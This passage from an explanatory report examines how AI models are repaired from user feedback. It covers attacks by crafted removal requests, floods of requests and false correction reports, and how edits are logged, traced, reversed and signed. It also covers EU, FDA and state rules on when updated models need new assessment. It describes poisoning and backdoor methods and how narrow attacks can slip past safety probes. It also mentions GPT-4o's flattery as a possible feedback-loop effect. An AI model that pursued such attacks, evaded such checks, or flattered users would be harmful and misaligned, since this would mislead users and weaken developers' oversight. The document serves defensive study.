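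These experiments used image classifiers, where an attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount. Changes to words are easier to notice. Researchers have only recently begun to study these attacks on language models. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) presents removal requests that change both a model's written reasoning and its final answer. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes requests that damage a model's knowledge of a person or thing that none of the requests mentions. This attacker needs no access to the training data or the model's internals before release.

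### Can the developer verify a removal request?

A developer can compare the submitted data with a record of the training data, but the check has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can stay within that tolerance. The developer could require an exact match by storing a hash of each item, a short code calculated from its contents. But that would reject data from an honest user who has only a re-saved copy of a photograph, with slightly different pixels.

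*Unlearn and Burn* tested six measures of the difference between images. Most detected altered images when the attacker could change them freely. When the attacker kept the changes small, most failed, and some scored the malicious images as closer to the originals than honest re-saved copies were. Human reviewers may do no better, since Hu and colleagues found their altered images hard to tell from the originals by eye.

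A safer design uses the submission only to find the matching item in the training data, then removes the stored version. This keeps altered images out of the process, but the developer has to retain all the data, and the attacker can still choose which genuine items to withdraw. Huang's team drew 3,000 random sets of ten genuine CIFAR-10 images and removed each set from a fresh copy of the model. Removing a typical set left the model with an error rate of 3.8% on the remaining training images, but removing the worst set left it with 30.9%.

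*Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who plans the withdrawal before training begins. The attacker contributes examples that pack a lot of useful information into a few items, and later asks the developer to remove exactly those items. The data improves the model at first, so a poisoning detector accepts it, and the removal request passes even a strict hash check. Withdrawing no more than 1% of the training data lowered accuracy by up to 50%. The attack required no knowledge of the model or the removal method.

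For language models, *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes that users only name what they want removed, and that the developer builds the examples used to remove it. An attacker then can't hide anything in the examples, but can still choose a subject whose removal will damage related knowledge. The developer also still has to decide whether the user has a right to make the request.

### Repairing the damage afterwards

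A developer can also try to restore the model after a harmful removal. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) proposes "healing", in which the developer keeps spare examples and replaces each removed item with a similar one. The developer then briefly trains the model on the replacements and the remaining data.

In one test, the team removed the influence of 25 deer images from a CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of 91.5%. Two common removal methods lowered its accuracy to 66.8% and 80.3%. Healing brought it back above 91%, slightly higher than the accuracy of a model retrained from scratch without the images.

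Much of the recovery came from the extra training, not the replacements. Training on the remaining data alone gave the best result in two of six comparisons and came close in the others. In a harder test on handwritten digits, one removal method lowered accuracy to 11.7%. Similar replacements raised it to 87.7%, but randomly chosen ones raised it to 92.7%.

Healing can also weaken privacy, because a close substitute can put back some of what the developer has just removed. This may defeat the purpose of an honest request. Healing also requires the remaining training data and a large reserve, which was 30% of the data in these tests, and it doesn't stop an attacker from sending another request.

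Retraining without the removed data was much safer. In a separate test on the same three image collections, the team removed up to 30% of the training images at random and retrained from scratch, and accuracy barely fell. With one of the faster methods, removing just 5% made the classifier no better than guessing. But random removals are a weak attack, and the team didn't establish how well retraining would withstand carefully chosen ones.

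### Too many repairs

An attacker may not need specially crafted requests if each request triggers a change to the weights. Xu and colleagues describe an attacker who poses as a normal user and sends a rapid stream of removal requests until the model loses its general abilities. This is a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unusable by overloading it. In their tests, even ordinary removals by gradient ascent ruined a model, so a service that processed requests one at a time could be vulnerable to requests that each look reasonable.

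False reports also use up reviewers' time, and urgent reports of real faults could get lost among them.

A limit on the number of updates prevents some of these attacks. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) includes such a limit for federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the results to a central server. When the server detects malicious participants, it removes their influence from the shared model. Without the limit, an attacker could repeatedly provoke removals so that training never settles.

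FedUP sets a minimum number of training rounds between removals. The server collects any new detections during that time and handles them together. FedUP suggests that even ten rounds may be enough, because the model usually recovers within a few.

A repair loop could collect flags and release one update for all of them, so an attacker who sends more reports wouldn't cause more weight changes. But the false reports would still go into the queue, and honest ones would have to wait with them. The developer can use a temporary filter for dangerous faults if someone notices them in the queue.

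### Attacks on real services

Gmail's spam filter learns from its users, and attackers have tried to exploit this. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Google's Elie Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spammers regularly tried to mislead the filter by marking huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't say whether, or how much, they changed the filter's decisions.

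Bursztein also describes false complaints against legitimate content. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its app store ranking. There is no evidence that this attack changed a model's weights, but it shows that people will organise to abuse a feedback system.

The Gmail attacks resemble those a repair loop would face, since the attackers used the same feedback channel as everyone else. But a spam filter makes a much simpler decision than a language model, and the successful attacks on language models described above were all experiments. They show that such attacks are possible under test conditions, but not how often anyone tries them or how well companies resist them.

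### Limits, trust and delay

Bursztein recommends preventing small groups of users from supplying much of the training data. A developer can cap the number of examples per account, or give each further example from the same account less weight. If each account could contribute five ratings per update, an attacker would need at least 40 accounts to get 200 ratings into the training set. Such limits stop an attacker with only one account, but Bursztein notes that they have encouraged a black market in accounts.

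Weighting feedback by trust makes new or hostile accounts less useful to an attacker. Researchers working on Meta's public chatbot *BlenderBot 3* (2022) compared methods that judged each message separately with methods that considered a user's whole record. Methods that used the whole record worked better, because hostile users tend to repeat their behaviour, and they did little harm when all users were honest. Early results on data from the live chatbot supported these findings.

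But an attacker can behave well until their account is trusted, or buy an account that already is. An honest newcomer who finds a serious fault may have little influence. The companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), also warns that hostile users behave differently on different services, so the best method for one chatbot may not suit another.

The developer could instead wait until several people independently report the same fault. This would prevent one malicious report from triggering an edit, but one person can control five accounts, and a campaign like the one against CNN's app can recruit thousands of real people. Waiting also delays the repair of rare faults, which perhaps only one or two users will ever see.

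Human reviewers can reject a plainly false claim, such as a 6-gram limit for paracetamol. They are less likely to notice one insecure setting in a working program. An attacker can also resubmit a rejected report in different words. If a reviewer wrongly approves 5% of false reports, and each decision is independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 versions gets through. Grouping similar reports before review would reduce this risk.

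*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that when fixed rules score a model's answers in reinforcement learning, there are no users' preference labels to poison. Scoring by fixed rules works for maths or for code with good tests, but it can't determine whether an answer was flattering or a refusal was justified.

Delaying an update gives the developer time to look for sudden clusters of similar reports and to compare the new model with the old one. It also gives the attacker fewer chances to learn from the results. General tests may still miss a narrow attack, as the steady TinyMMLU scores in Hillel's experiments suggest. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that an attack on one topic could leave a safety detector's overall scores almost normal, and that secret test questions protected only the topics they covered.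 Delay alone doesn't remove poisoned data, and a patient attacker can spread reports over several months. Genuine faults also stay in the model while the developer waits.

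## What records make it possible to trace and undo an edit?

Suppose a user complains that last Tuesday a health assistant gave 6 grams as the daily limit for paracetamol. An investigator has to find which weights produced the answer and which edit caused it. This is fairly easy if the developer kept an edit log and the old checkpoints. Without them, researchers can sometimes recover an edit from the weights alone, but success depends heavily on the editing method. Undoing the edit can be harder than finding it, because later edits may depend on it.

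Many organisations would struggle with the first question. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which version was live, with which prompts and settings, and who approved it, but such details are often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and emails. The paper proposes a single chronological record that includes technical details, approvals and waivers.

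### One entry in an edit log

This invented entry shows what such a record could contain for one edit.

| Field | Sample value | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint hash | 7c1e…90ab | Exactly which weights the entry describes |
| Parent checkpoint | 3fa8…12d4 | Which weights the edit started from |
| Trigger | Conversation 88214, answer "4 grams" | What someone flagged |
| Correction | "6 grams", supplied by the user | What the edit taught the model |
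| Detector | Report classifier, version 12, score 0.81 (threshold 0.80) | Why the flag led to an edit |
| Approver | Automatic rule 7, no human review | Who or what allowed it |
| Data | Edit request 5520, protected text sample 3 | What went into the calculation |
| Code and machine | Editor 2.3, compiler and processor type | How to repeat the calculation |
| Random seed | 4471 | Which random choices the program made |
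| Test results | MMLU unchanged, dose questions not run | What the release gate could have caught |
| Release times | Tuesday 09:40 to 14:40, all users | Who might have received bad answers |

In this case the user's "correction" replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The score barely passed the threshold, nobody reviewed the report, and the release gate didn't test doses. The developer can now look for other edits that passed under the same rule.

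The developer has to record the checkpoint's hash with every answer, because several checkpoints serve users at once during a staged release or an A/B test, and the edit log doesn't show which one a particular user reached. Each record also needs the versions of the system prompt and filters, since those can change an answer too.

### From a bad answer to its cause

Later checkpoints inherit an edit, so the checkpoint that gave the wrong dose may not be the one that introduced the error. If the model last gave the right dose 30 days earlier, a loop that releases a checkpoint every five hours could have released 144 since then. The investigator can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. This takes at most eight tests if the fault appeared once and stayed. Each test should include several answers because the model's output is partly random.

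Finding the first faulty checkpoint may still not reveal the full cause. The accumulated change from earlier edits may have brought the model close to a tipping point, and the last edit may have added only a little more. If that edit combined thousands of flags, as reinforcement learning updates do, investigators can use the log to trace the fault to a batch of data but not to a single conversation.

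It is also safer for a developer to keep the old weights, because recreating them from the recorded data, code and seed is unreliable. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied quantisation, a much simpler step than training, which compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. None of the 198 popular repositories of quantised models they examined recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, they could not reproduce any of the main compressed files exactly from the published information. After supplying two missing settings, they could reproduce seven of eight files on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

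### Why subtracting an edit doesn't undo it

A developer could save the difference between the weights before and after each edit, then subtract that difference to undo the edit. This works for the most recent edit, apart from rounding error. It can fail for an older edit, because later edits were calculated from weights that already included it.

The earlier two-drug example used the keys (1, 0) for paracetamol and (0.6, 0.8) for ibuprofen. The first ROME edit changed the top row of weights by (−2, 0), and the second added (0.72, 0.96) to that row to repair the ibuprofen dose. Suppose the developer now subtracts the first edit.

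| State of the model | Top row of weights | Paracetamol (g per day) | Ibuprofen (g per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (6, −3) | 6 | 1.2 |
| After the first edit | (4, −3) | 4 | 0 |
| After the second edit | (4.72, −2.04) | 4.72 | 1.2 |
| First edit subtracted | (6.72, −2.04) | 6.72 | 2.4 |
| If the first edit had never happened | (6, −3) | 6 | 1.2 |

Subtracting the first edit removes its damage but leaves the second edit's repair in place, so the model now gives twice the correct dose of ibuprofen. The second edit only repaired that damage, so it would have changed nothing without the first edit.

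*Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (Ramesh, 2026) found the same dependence on order in an assistant's running memory of a conversation, which is separate from its weights. Subtracting a statement's saved effect gave the right result only if the differences the statement had caused in later updates cancelled out. Returning to a saved state and replaying the rest of the conversation without the statement worked in all 80 test cases.

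A developer can do the same with weights by going back to the checkpoint before the unwanted edit and redoing every later edit without it. This requires the inputs to all those edits, not just the weight changes they produced. Replay is less exact for a loop like Cursor's, because later updates learn from conversations with the faulty model. Users would have said different things to a different model, and those conversations aren't in any log because they never happened.

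### Removing one edit from the running sums

Batch-equivalent editing offers a shorter route. The method from Liu and colleagues calculates the weights from the original matrix *W*₀ and two running sums, *A* and *B*, to which each edit adds one term. To remove an edit with key *k* and correction *r*, the developer would subtract its terms and recalculate:

*A*′ = *A* − *λ*₁*kk*ᵀ

*B*′ = *B* − *λ*₁*rk*ᵀ

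*W*′ = *W*₀ + *B*′(*A*′)⁻¹

In exact arithmetic, the result is the same as if the edit had never been made, wherever it came in the series. This follows from the formula rather than from a test. In the drug example, removing the paracetamol edit leaves *B* at zero, because the original model already had the right ibuprofen dose. The weights return to their original values, and ibuprofen stays at 1.2 grams.

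The conditions for batch equivalence still apply. These include using fixed keys and corrections from the original model, and independent targets for each layer. Rounding can leave a trace of the removed edit, so rebuilding both sums from the remaining edits is safer than subtracting the removed edit from the old totals.

The method can add edits without a list of earlier ones, but a developer who wants to remove an edit needs its key and correction. Recalculating them later may not give exactly the same values, because the editor finds each new value through a search. Storing them for one layer of Llama 3 8B takes only about 74 kilobytes (18,432 numbers at four bytes each).

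Removing a false edit matters more with this method than with ordinary sequential editing. Suppose the original model correctly gives 4 grams, a false report changes this to 6, and the developer tries to correct it by adding a new edit with the value 4. The sums now contain two conflicting values for the same key, and with the weights from the earlier example (*λ*₁ = 100, *λ*₂ = 1), the model gives about 5 grams. The developer has to remove the false edit to get back to 4.

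### Finding edits without a log

An investigator may have only the current weights, for example if someone edited a downloaded model and passed it on. Detectors can often show whether a particular fact was edited, but *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of editing, points out that these detectors need training examples and a list of facts to check.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to recover an edit's new answer without such a list. They made 600 edits, placed each edited matrix in the model and trained one of the model's layers to output that edit's new answer. The input was always the same meaningless sequence, so the information had to come from the edited weights. They then tested the method on new edits, one per model.

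| Editing method | Models | New answer correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | Four models, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | 91–99% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B | 2–3% |

The method reveals the new answer, such as "6 grams", but not which drug it belongs to. AlphaEdit's low score is a warning to developers that an editing method designed to protect old facts can also make edits much harder to trace.

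Youssef and colleagues tried to reverse edits by removing the strongest components of the edited matrix, where ROME's changes tend to be concentrated. After single ROME edits, this restored the original model's next word in 63% of cases on Qwen2.5-7B and 94% on GPT-2 XL. After 1,000 facts were edited in groups of 100 with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the best results ranged from 49% to 81%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried many cut-offs and reported the one that worked best, which an investigator couldn't identify without the original model.

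This approach removes good edits along with bad ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse 50 of 100 edits while keeping the other 50. Their method learns which entries within the strongest components to shrink. It doesn't need the original model, but someone must first identify the edits to reverse. The table shows how often, on CounterFact, the next word after reversal matched the original model's for the reversed facts and the edited model's for the others.

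| Way of reversing edits | GPT-2 XL with ROME: reversed | GPT-2 XL with ROME: others kept | Llama 3 8B with MEMIT: reversed | Llama 3 8B with MEMIT: others kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the strongest components | 95% | 21% | 61% | 24% |
| Edit the chosen facts back with AlphaEdit | 85% | 85% | 59% | 77% |
| Shrink selected entries | 96% | 74% | 59% | 55% |

On Llama 3, editing the facts back restored the chosen facts as well as the new method did, and kept more of the others. But the new method kept more of the others on many of the paper's tests with ZsRE questions. Both methods failed to restore about four in ten of the chosen facts on Llama 3, so neither is reliable enough to replace a log.

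Investigators can learn more about an edit if they also have the model's earlier weights, even when the log entry is wrong or missing. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, found that the main directions of the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base correspond to newly learned behaviours. By monitoring activity along those directions, they detected prompts about topics that a developer had tried to erase, with up to 95.42% accuracy. They could also steer a model to recover some of the erased information. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies such comparisons to hidden backdoors, including some designed to evade particular methods.

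### What a signature proves

A dishonest employee, or an attacker with access to the log, might change an entry to hide an edit, but cryptographic records can expose this. The developer hashes the checkpoint and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file hasn't changed since. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, also ties each signature to a verified login identity and records it in a shared log (*Sentry*, 2025).

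The developer can protect the edit log in a similar way. In *Atlas* (2025), a system for recording a model's history, each signed record includes the hashes of the records it builds on. The log repeatedly combines its hashes in pairs until a single hash remains. Changing any old entry changes that final hash, so the developer can't rewrite the log without being detected if an outside party keeps copies of the final hash.

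If the server checks each checkpoint's signature when loading it and records the checkpoint's hash with each answer, these records can show which checkpoint produced the answer. Outsiders still have to trust the server's report, unless special hardware signs a statement of what the server ran. The chain of parent checkpoints can also reveal a missing entry, because a checkpoint will list a parent that isn't in the log.

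These records don't prove that an edit was sound. The false paracetamol correction would get a valid signature, and the log would record its high detector score. Liu and Tsai make the same point about compressed models, where someone who adds a backdoor can sign the result as validly as an honest publisher. A signature on the full-precision weights also doesn't cover the compressed copy that users often run. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) adds that signing only the weights leaves prompt templates and settings unprotected, so the developer should sign the whole release.

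### Private text in a permanent record

A useful edit log contains text that a developer may not want to keep. The flagged output might include someone's home address or instructions for making a weapon. If a woman asks the developer to remove her address from the model, the log entry recording the removal could become a permanent copy of the address. A duty to delete her data may then cover the log as well.

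The developer can keep the text in a separate, restricted store and put only a reference and a hash in the log. The developer can then delete the text without breaking the chain of hashes. A plain hash doesn't protect short items such as phone numbers, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the developer keeps that value secret and deletes it with the text.

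Removing the text doesn't remove everything private, because the weight differences can reveal it too. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) showed that these differences can be used to identify an edit's subject. In the drug example, the first edit changes the top row by (−2, 0), which lies exactly along the paracetamol key. Someone who runs a list of drug names through the model can find the name whose key matches that change. On Llama 3 8B, the attack recovered over 99% of the edited subjects, given the weights before and after and a list of candidates that included the right ones. Stored differences, and the keys kept for the running sums, therefore need the same protection as the original text.

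Old checkpoints raise the same problem, because any saved before the removal may still contain the address. Deleting those checkpoints protects her privacy but prevents investigators from rerunning them. The developer can still keep their hashes, which identify the file that was in use without preserving its contents. In batch-equivalent editing, if the developer deletes an edit's key and correction before taking its terms out of the sums, they can no longer remove the edit exactly.

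Proving the deletion to the woman is even harder. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) notes that even retraining from scratch can't prove it to an outside observer, and argues that developers have to build in evidence from the start. In *Deletion You Can Check* (2026), a routine update shifted a measure of deletion although it had deleted nothing, so an auditor would need the log to know which updates came between the removal and the test.

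### The cost of keeping every checkpoint

The storage needed depends on the size of the model and how many weights each update changes. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes. Keeping all 1,752 checkpoints from a year of updates made every five hours would take about 3,500 terabytes.

Storing only the changed weights could take far less space than storing a full copy. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of 16-bit weights stayed the same after one step of reinforcement learning, because most changes were too small to survive rounding. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a patch of about 140 megabytes could replace a 14-gigabyte copy. Each patch contains the new values rather than the differences, so applying it reproduces the next checkpoint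 exactly.

A five-hour update may include many steps, and small changes add up. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that typically 70% or more of the weights stayed the same over a whole stage of training. That leaves up to 30% changed, or more under an exact comparison, since the study ignored changes below 0.00001. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) gives the approximate size of an uncompressed patch:

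*ρN*(*b*ᵥ + *b*ᵢ)

*ρ* is the share of weights that changed, *N* is the number of weights, and *b*ᵥ and *b*ᵢ are the bytes needed to store each new value and its position. If 30% of the weights change, and each value and each position takes two bytes, a patch is 60% as large as a full copy. The table gives estimates for a year of updates.

| Model | One full copy | Every full copy | Patches at 1% of full size | Patches at 60% of full size |
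|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights | 62 GB | 109 TB | 1.1 TB | 65 TB |
| 1 trillion weights | 2 TB | 3,500 TB | 35 TB | 2,100 TB |

Patches also have to be applied in order, so one damaged patch could make every later checkpoint unrecoverable. Saving a full copy each week would limit that risk and add about 104 terabytes of storage a year for the trillion-weight model.

These estimates cover only the weights needed to reproduce answers. Training usually also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, along with running averages that determine the next update. A developer who wants to restart training from an old checkpoint and replay later updates has to save those too, which takes several times as much space. It may be enough to save them weekly and keep only the smaller 16-bit patches in between.

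## When does a changed model need a new assessment?

A safety assessment covers one version of a model. After a thousand small updates, the model in use may differ greatly from the one that passed, even if no single update mattered much. An edit log can show how the model changed, but not when the assessment stopped being valid. Under most rules, the need for a new assessment depends on the size of a single change, and few rules clearly cover the combined effect of small ones. Among laws, the US rules for medical devices come closest to covering it, because the regulator asks manufacturers to consider the combined effect of all planned changes in advance.

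### What the EU counts as a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for hiring and education, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Before release, the provider (usually the company that puts the system on the market) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets requirements such as those on risk management, human oversight and accuracy.

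Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a change after release is a substantial modification if it meets both of these conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using it, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider does this assessment itself, without an outside body. The provider may not have to repeat every test. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, notes that the EU's general product guidance doesn't require new tests of anything the change didn't affect.

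Whether a change is substantial depends on its effects, not on how many weights were changed. An edit to one layer could be substantial if it made a medical assistant recommend dangerous doses, while a full retraining might not be. CERRE suggests that regulators list the types of change that can alter a system's risks, including fine-tuning on different data, training on new human feedback, unlearning and changes to filters, all of which a repair loop may use.

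Many ordinary updates are hard to classify. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer uses AI to rank job applicants and regularly retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications. The purpose and type of data stay the same, but the system's accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes require a new assessment.

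An update to one system can also make another system perform worse, even if nobody changed the second one. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to set its threshold for raising an alarm after the operation. An update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system was tested with the old estimates and may now perform worse. It isn't clear that either system has had a substantial modification, although the risk to patients has changed.

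A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought becomes the provider of the modified version and takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that runs its own repair loop could therefore become responsible for the new assessment. The original provider must then normally supply technical documentation, information about known faults and access for testing.

### Changes planned in advance

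The AI Act makes an exception for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed the change at that point.

This exception is hard to apply to a repair loop, because the provider can't know in advance which errors users will flag. But it can plan the procedure for corrections and set limits on the result. For example, the plan for a health assistant might allow corrections to drug doses once a pharmacist has reviewed them, and require every new checkpoint to stay above a fixed score on a dosing test. That plan would cover correcting the paracetamol limit, but not teaching the assistant to prescribe drugs, which would change the system's purpose.

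The Act doesn't specify how detailed such a plan must be. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, which affects how often they need another. This gives them a reason to write broad plans. But CERRE also reads the exception as covering only changes within the limits of the original risk assessment, so a plan to "fix whatever users report" would be a weak defence if the fixes created a new danger.

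A developer might consider an A/B test that gives some users an updated model to be research, while a regulator might treat it as deployment of a modified system. For high-risk systems, the Act separately allows testing in real conditions, but requires a test plan, registration, official oversight and the participants' informed consent. A developer who tests a new checkpoint on users every few hours would struggle to meet those requirements each time.

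### Feedback loops, logs and monitoring

Some duties apply whether or not an update is substantial. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. If a system keeps learning, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. GPT‑4o's flattery may have come partly from such a feedback loop, though this duty wouldn't usually cover a general chatbot like ChatGPT, which is not normally a high-risk system. Where appropriate, providers must also guard against poisoned training data.

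Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, including events that help identify new risks or a substantial modification. Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs mainly record how the system operates, so they don't replace an edit log. Six months is also short for investigating a slow decline, because the logs needed to compare today's answers with those from nine months ago may be gone.

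Providers must also monitor their systems after release and look for problems that need correcting. A repair loop's detector could do only part of this monitoring. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, has been in force since July 27, 2026 and postponed the main high-risk requirements:

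- **December 2, 2027** for the listed uses, such as hiring and education.
- **August 2, 2028** for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly after it. A recruitment system released in November 2027 could therefore receive many small updates without having to meet these requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

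### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind a chatbot. Such a model may never have had a conformity assessment, so there may be no approved version to compare an update with. The Commission instead considers who changed the model and how much computing power they used.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that a model legally remains the same model through all later development by its original developer, including fine-tuning. The developer's updates would therefore not create a new model, however many there were, although its existing duties would continue.

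According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, its duties cover only the modification. The threshold is easy to measure, but the amount of computing is a poor guide to harm, since earlier experiments damaged models with edits that needed very little computing.

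The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, partly fills the gap for the most powerful ones. A developer that signs it must update its safety report if a change seriously undermines the reasons for considering the model safe enough. For its most capable models on the market, the developer must also send regulators an updated report at least every six months unless, for example, the model hasn't changed. Each of these reports covers the effects of all the model updates since the last one, however small each update was.

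### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for planned changes. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

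In its December 2024 guidance on AI devices, the FDA recommends that a plan contain:

- **A description of the changes**, including whether software or people will apply them, and whether they will reach every device.
- **A protocol** for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with pass marks set in advance.
- **An impact assessment** that covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

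The changes should be specific, limited in number and testable, and they should keep the device within its intended use. A plan might cover retraining to improve accuracy, or making image-analysis software work with another type of scanner. The manufacturer shouldn't release an update that misses its pass mark.

A plan that specifies the changes and tests is stricter than a general promise to test updates, and it suits repeated repairs to a model with a narrow task. A manufacturer could plan to retrain a dosing assistant on reviewed corrections and test each version on the same set of doses. Such a plan would be much harder to write for an assistant that answers any medical question and learns from any complaint.

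The guidance allows software to apply updates automatically, so it could cover devices that learn continuously. Experience with such devices is limited. In 2019, the FDA noted that the AI devices it had authorised typically used "locked" algorithms, which don't change with use. Caption Health's software for guiding heart ultrasound scans, authorised in 2020, was an early device with a change control plan, but a plan for later changes doesn't mean that a device learns from each patient.

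Many manufacturers get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The law also requires them to compare the new device with the existing one as the FDA authorised it, before any changes under its plan. This prevents the "bio-creep" that Feng and colleagues simulated, in which small losses in one product lower the standard for the next. The rule doesn't by itself stop a device from getting worse while it is in use.

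### State laws and developers' own triggers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so repeated updates could bring a model under the law. The developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a report.

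The version of New York's RAISE Act that state lawmakers passed in June 2025 required large developers to review their safety protocols every year and take account of changes in their models' capabilities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. An annual protocol review can draw attention to accumulated changes, but it isn't a new test of the model.

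Some developers have set clearer triggers for themselves. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It also required one after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their policies, so these figures are examples of cumulative triggers and may not match current practice.

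OpenAI's April 2025 framework relies more on judgement. It covers small updates that produce an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and new conditions of use that make an earlier safety report unsuitable. All three policies focus on severe dangers, such as help with making weapons. A model that gradually became less accurate or more flattering might never trigger a new evaluation under them.

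### A thousand small updates

The table shows how each rule would apply if a developer made a thousand updates, none of which would need a new assessment on its own.

| Rule | Would the updates trigger a new assessment or report? |
|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules, unplanned changes | Unclear, because the definition refers to "a change" and doesn't mention a series |
| EU high-risk rules, planned changes | No, as long as the updates stay within the documented plan |
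| EU general-purpose rules, original developer | No new model, but a signatory to the Code may owe a report every six months |
| EU general-purpose rules, another company | Only if the updates count together and use more than a third of the original computing |
| FDA change control plan | No new application if every update follows the plan, which should already cover the cumulative effect |
| California's SB 53 | Depends on how the developer defines a substantial modification |
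| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Yes, after six months of accumulated improvements |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Only if capability rises unexpectedly, or an earlier safety report no longer fits |

In the EU, whether an unplanned change requires a new assessment depends on which earlier version the model is compared with. The definition refers to the initial assessment, which suggests comparing the latest version with the one assessed. That comparison would reveal the total loss across all the edits. But the definition also refers to "a change", which could allow comparing each version only with the previous one.

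Even if no update triggered a new assessment, the provider could still be breaking the rule that a high-risk system must perform consistently. The gap is therefore mainly in enforcement, because there may be no requirement to repeat the full assessment when the total loss becomes serious.

CERRE proposes a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. It otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the regime. Companies including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input to its series of reports. This check would close much of the gap, but it isn't law, and CERRE says regulators should weigh it against the extra work for providers.

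Regulators could likewise apply a compute threshold to each update separately or to all updates combined. If each update by another company used 0.05% of the original model's training compute, the combined total would pass a threshold of one third at update 667, but no single update would come close.

### Approving the process or each version

Approving the update process in advance makes frequent repairs possible. If an outside assessment took a week, a loop with a five-hour cycle would produce 33 newer versions before the assessment finished. The developer would have to leave known faults in the model or have outdated versions assessed. CERRE also warns that if too many updates require a new assessment, providers may avoid improving their systems.

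A regulator who approves a process can also examine parts of the loop that a test of one version would miss, such as how the developer measures the detector's mistakes, who can approve an edit, and whether the release gate compares each checkpoint with a fixed baseline.

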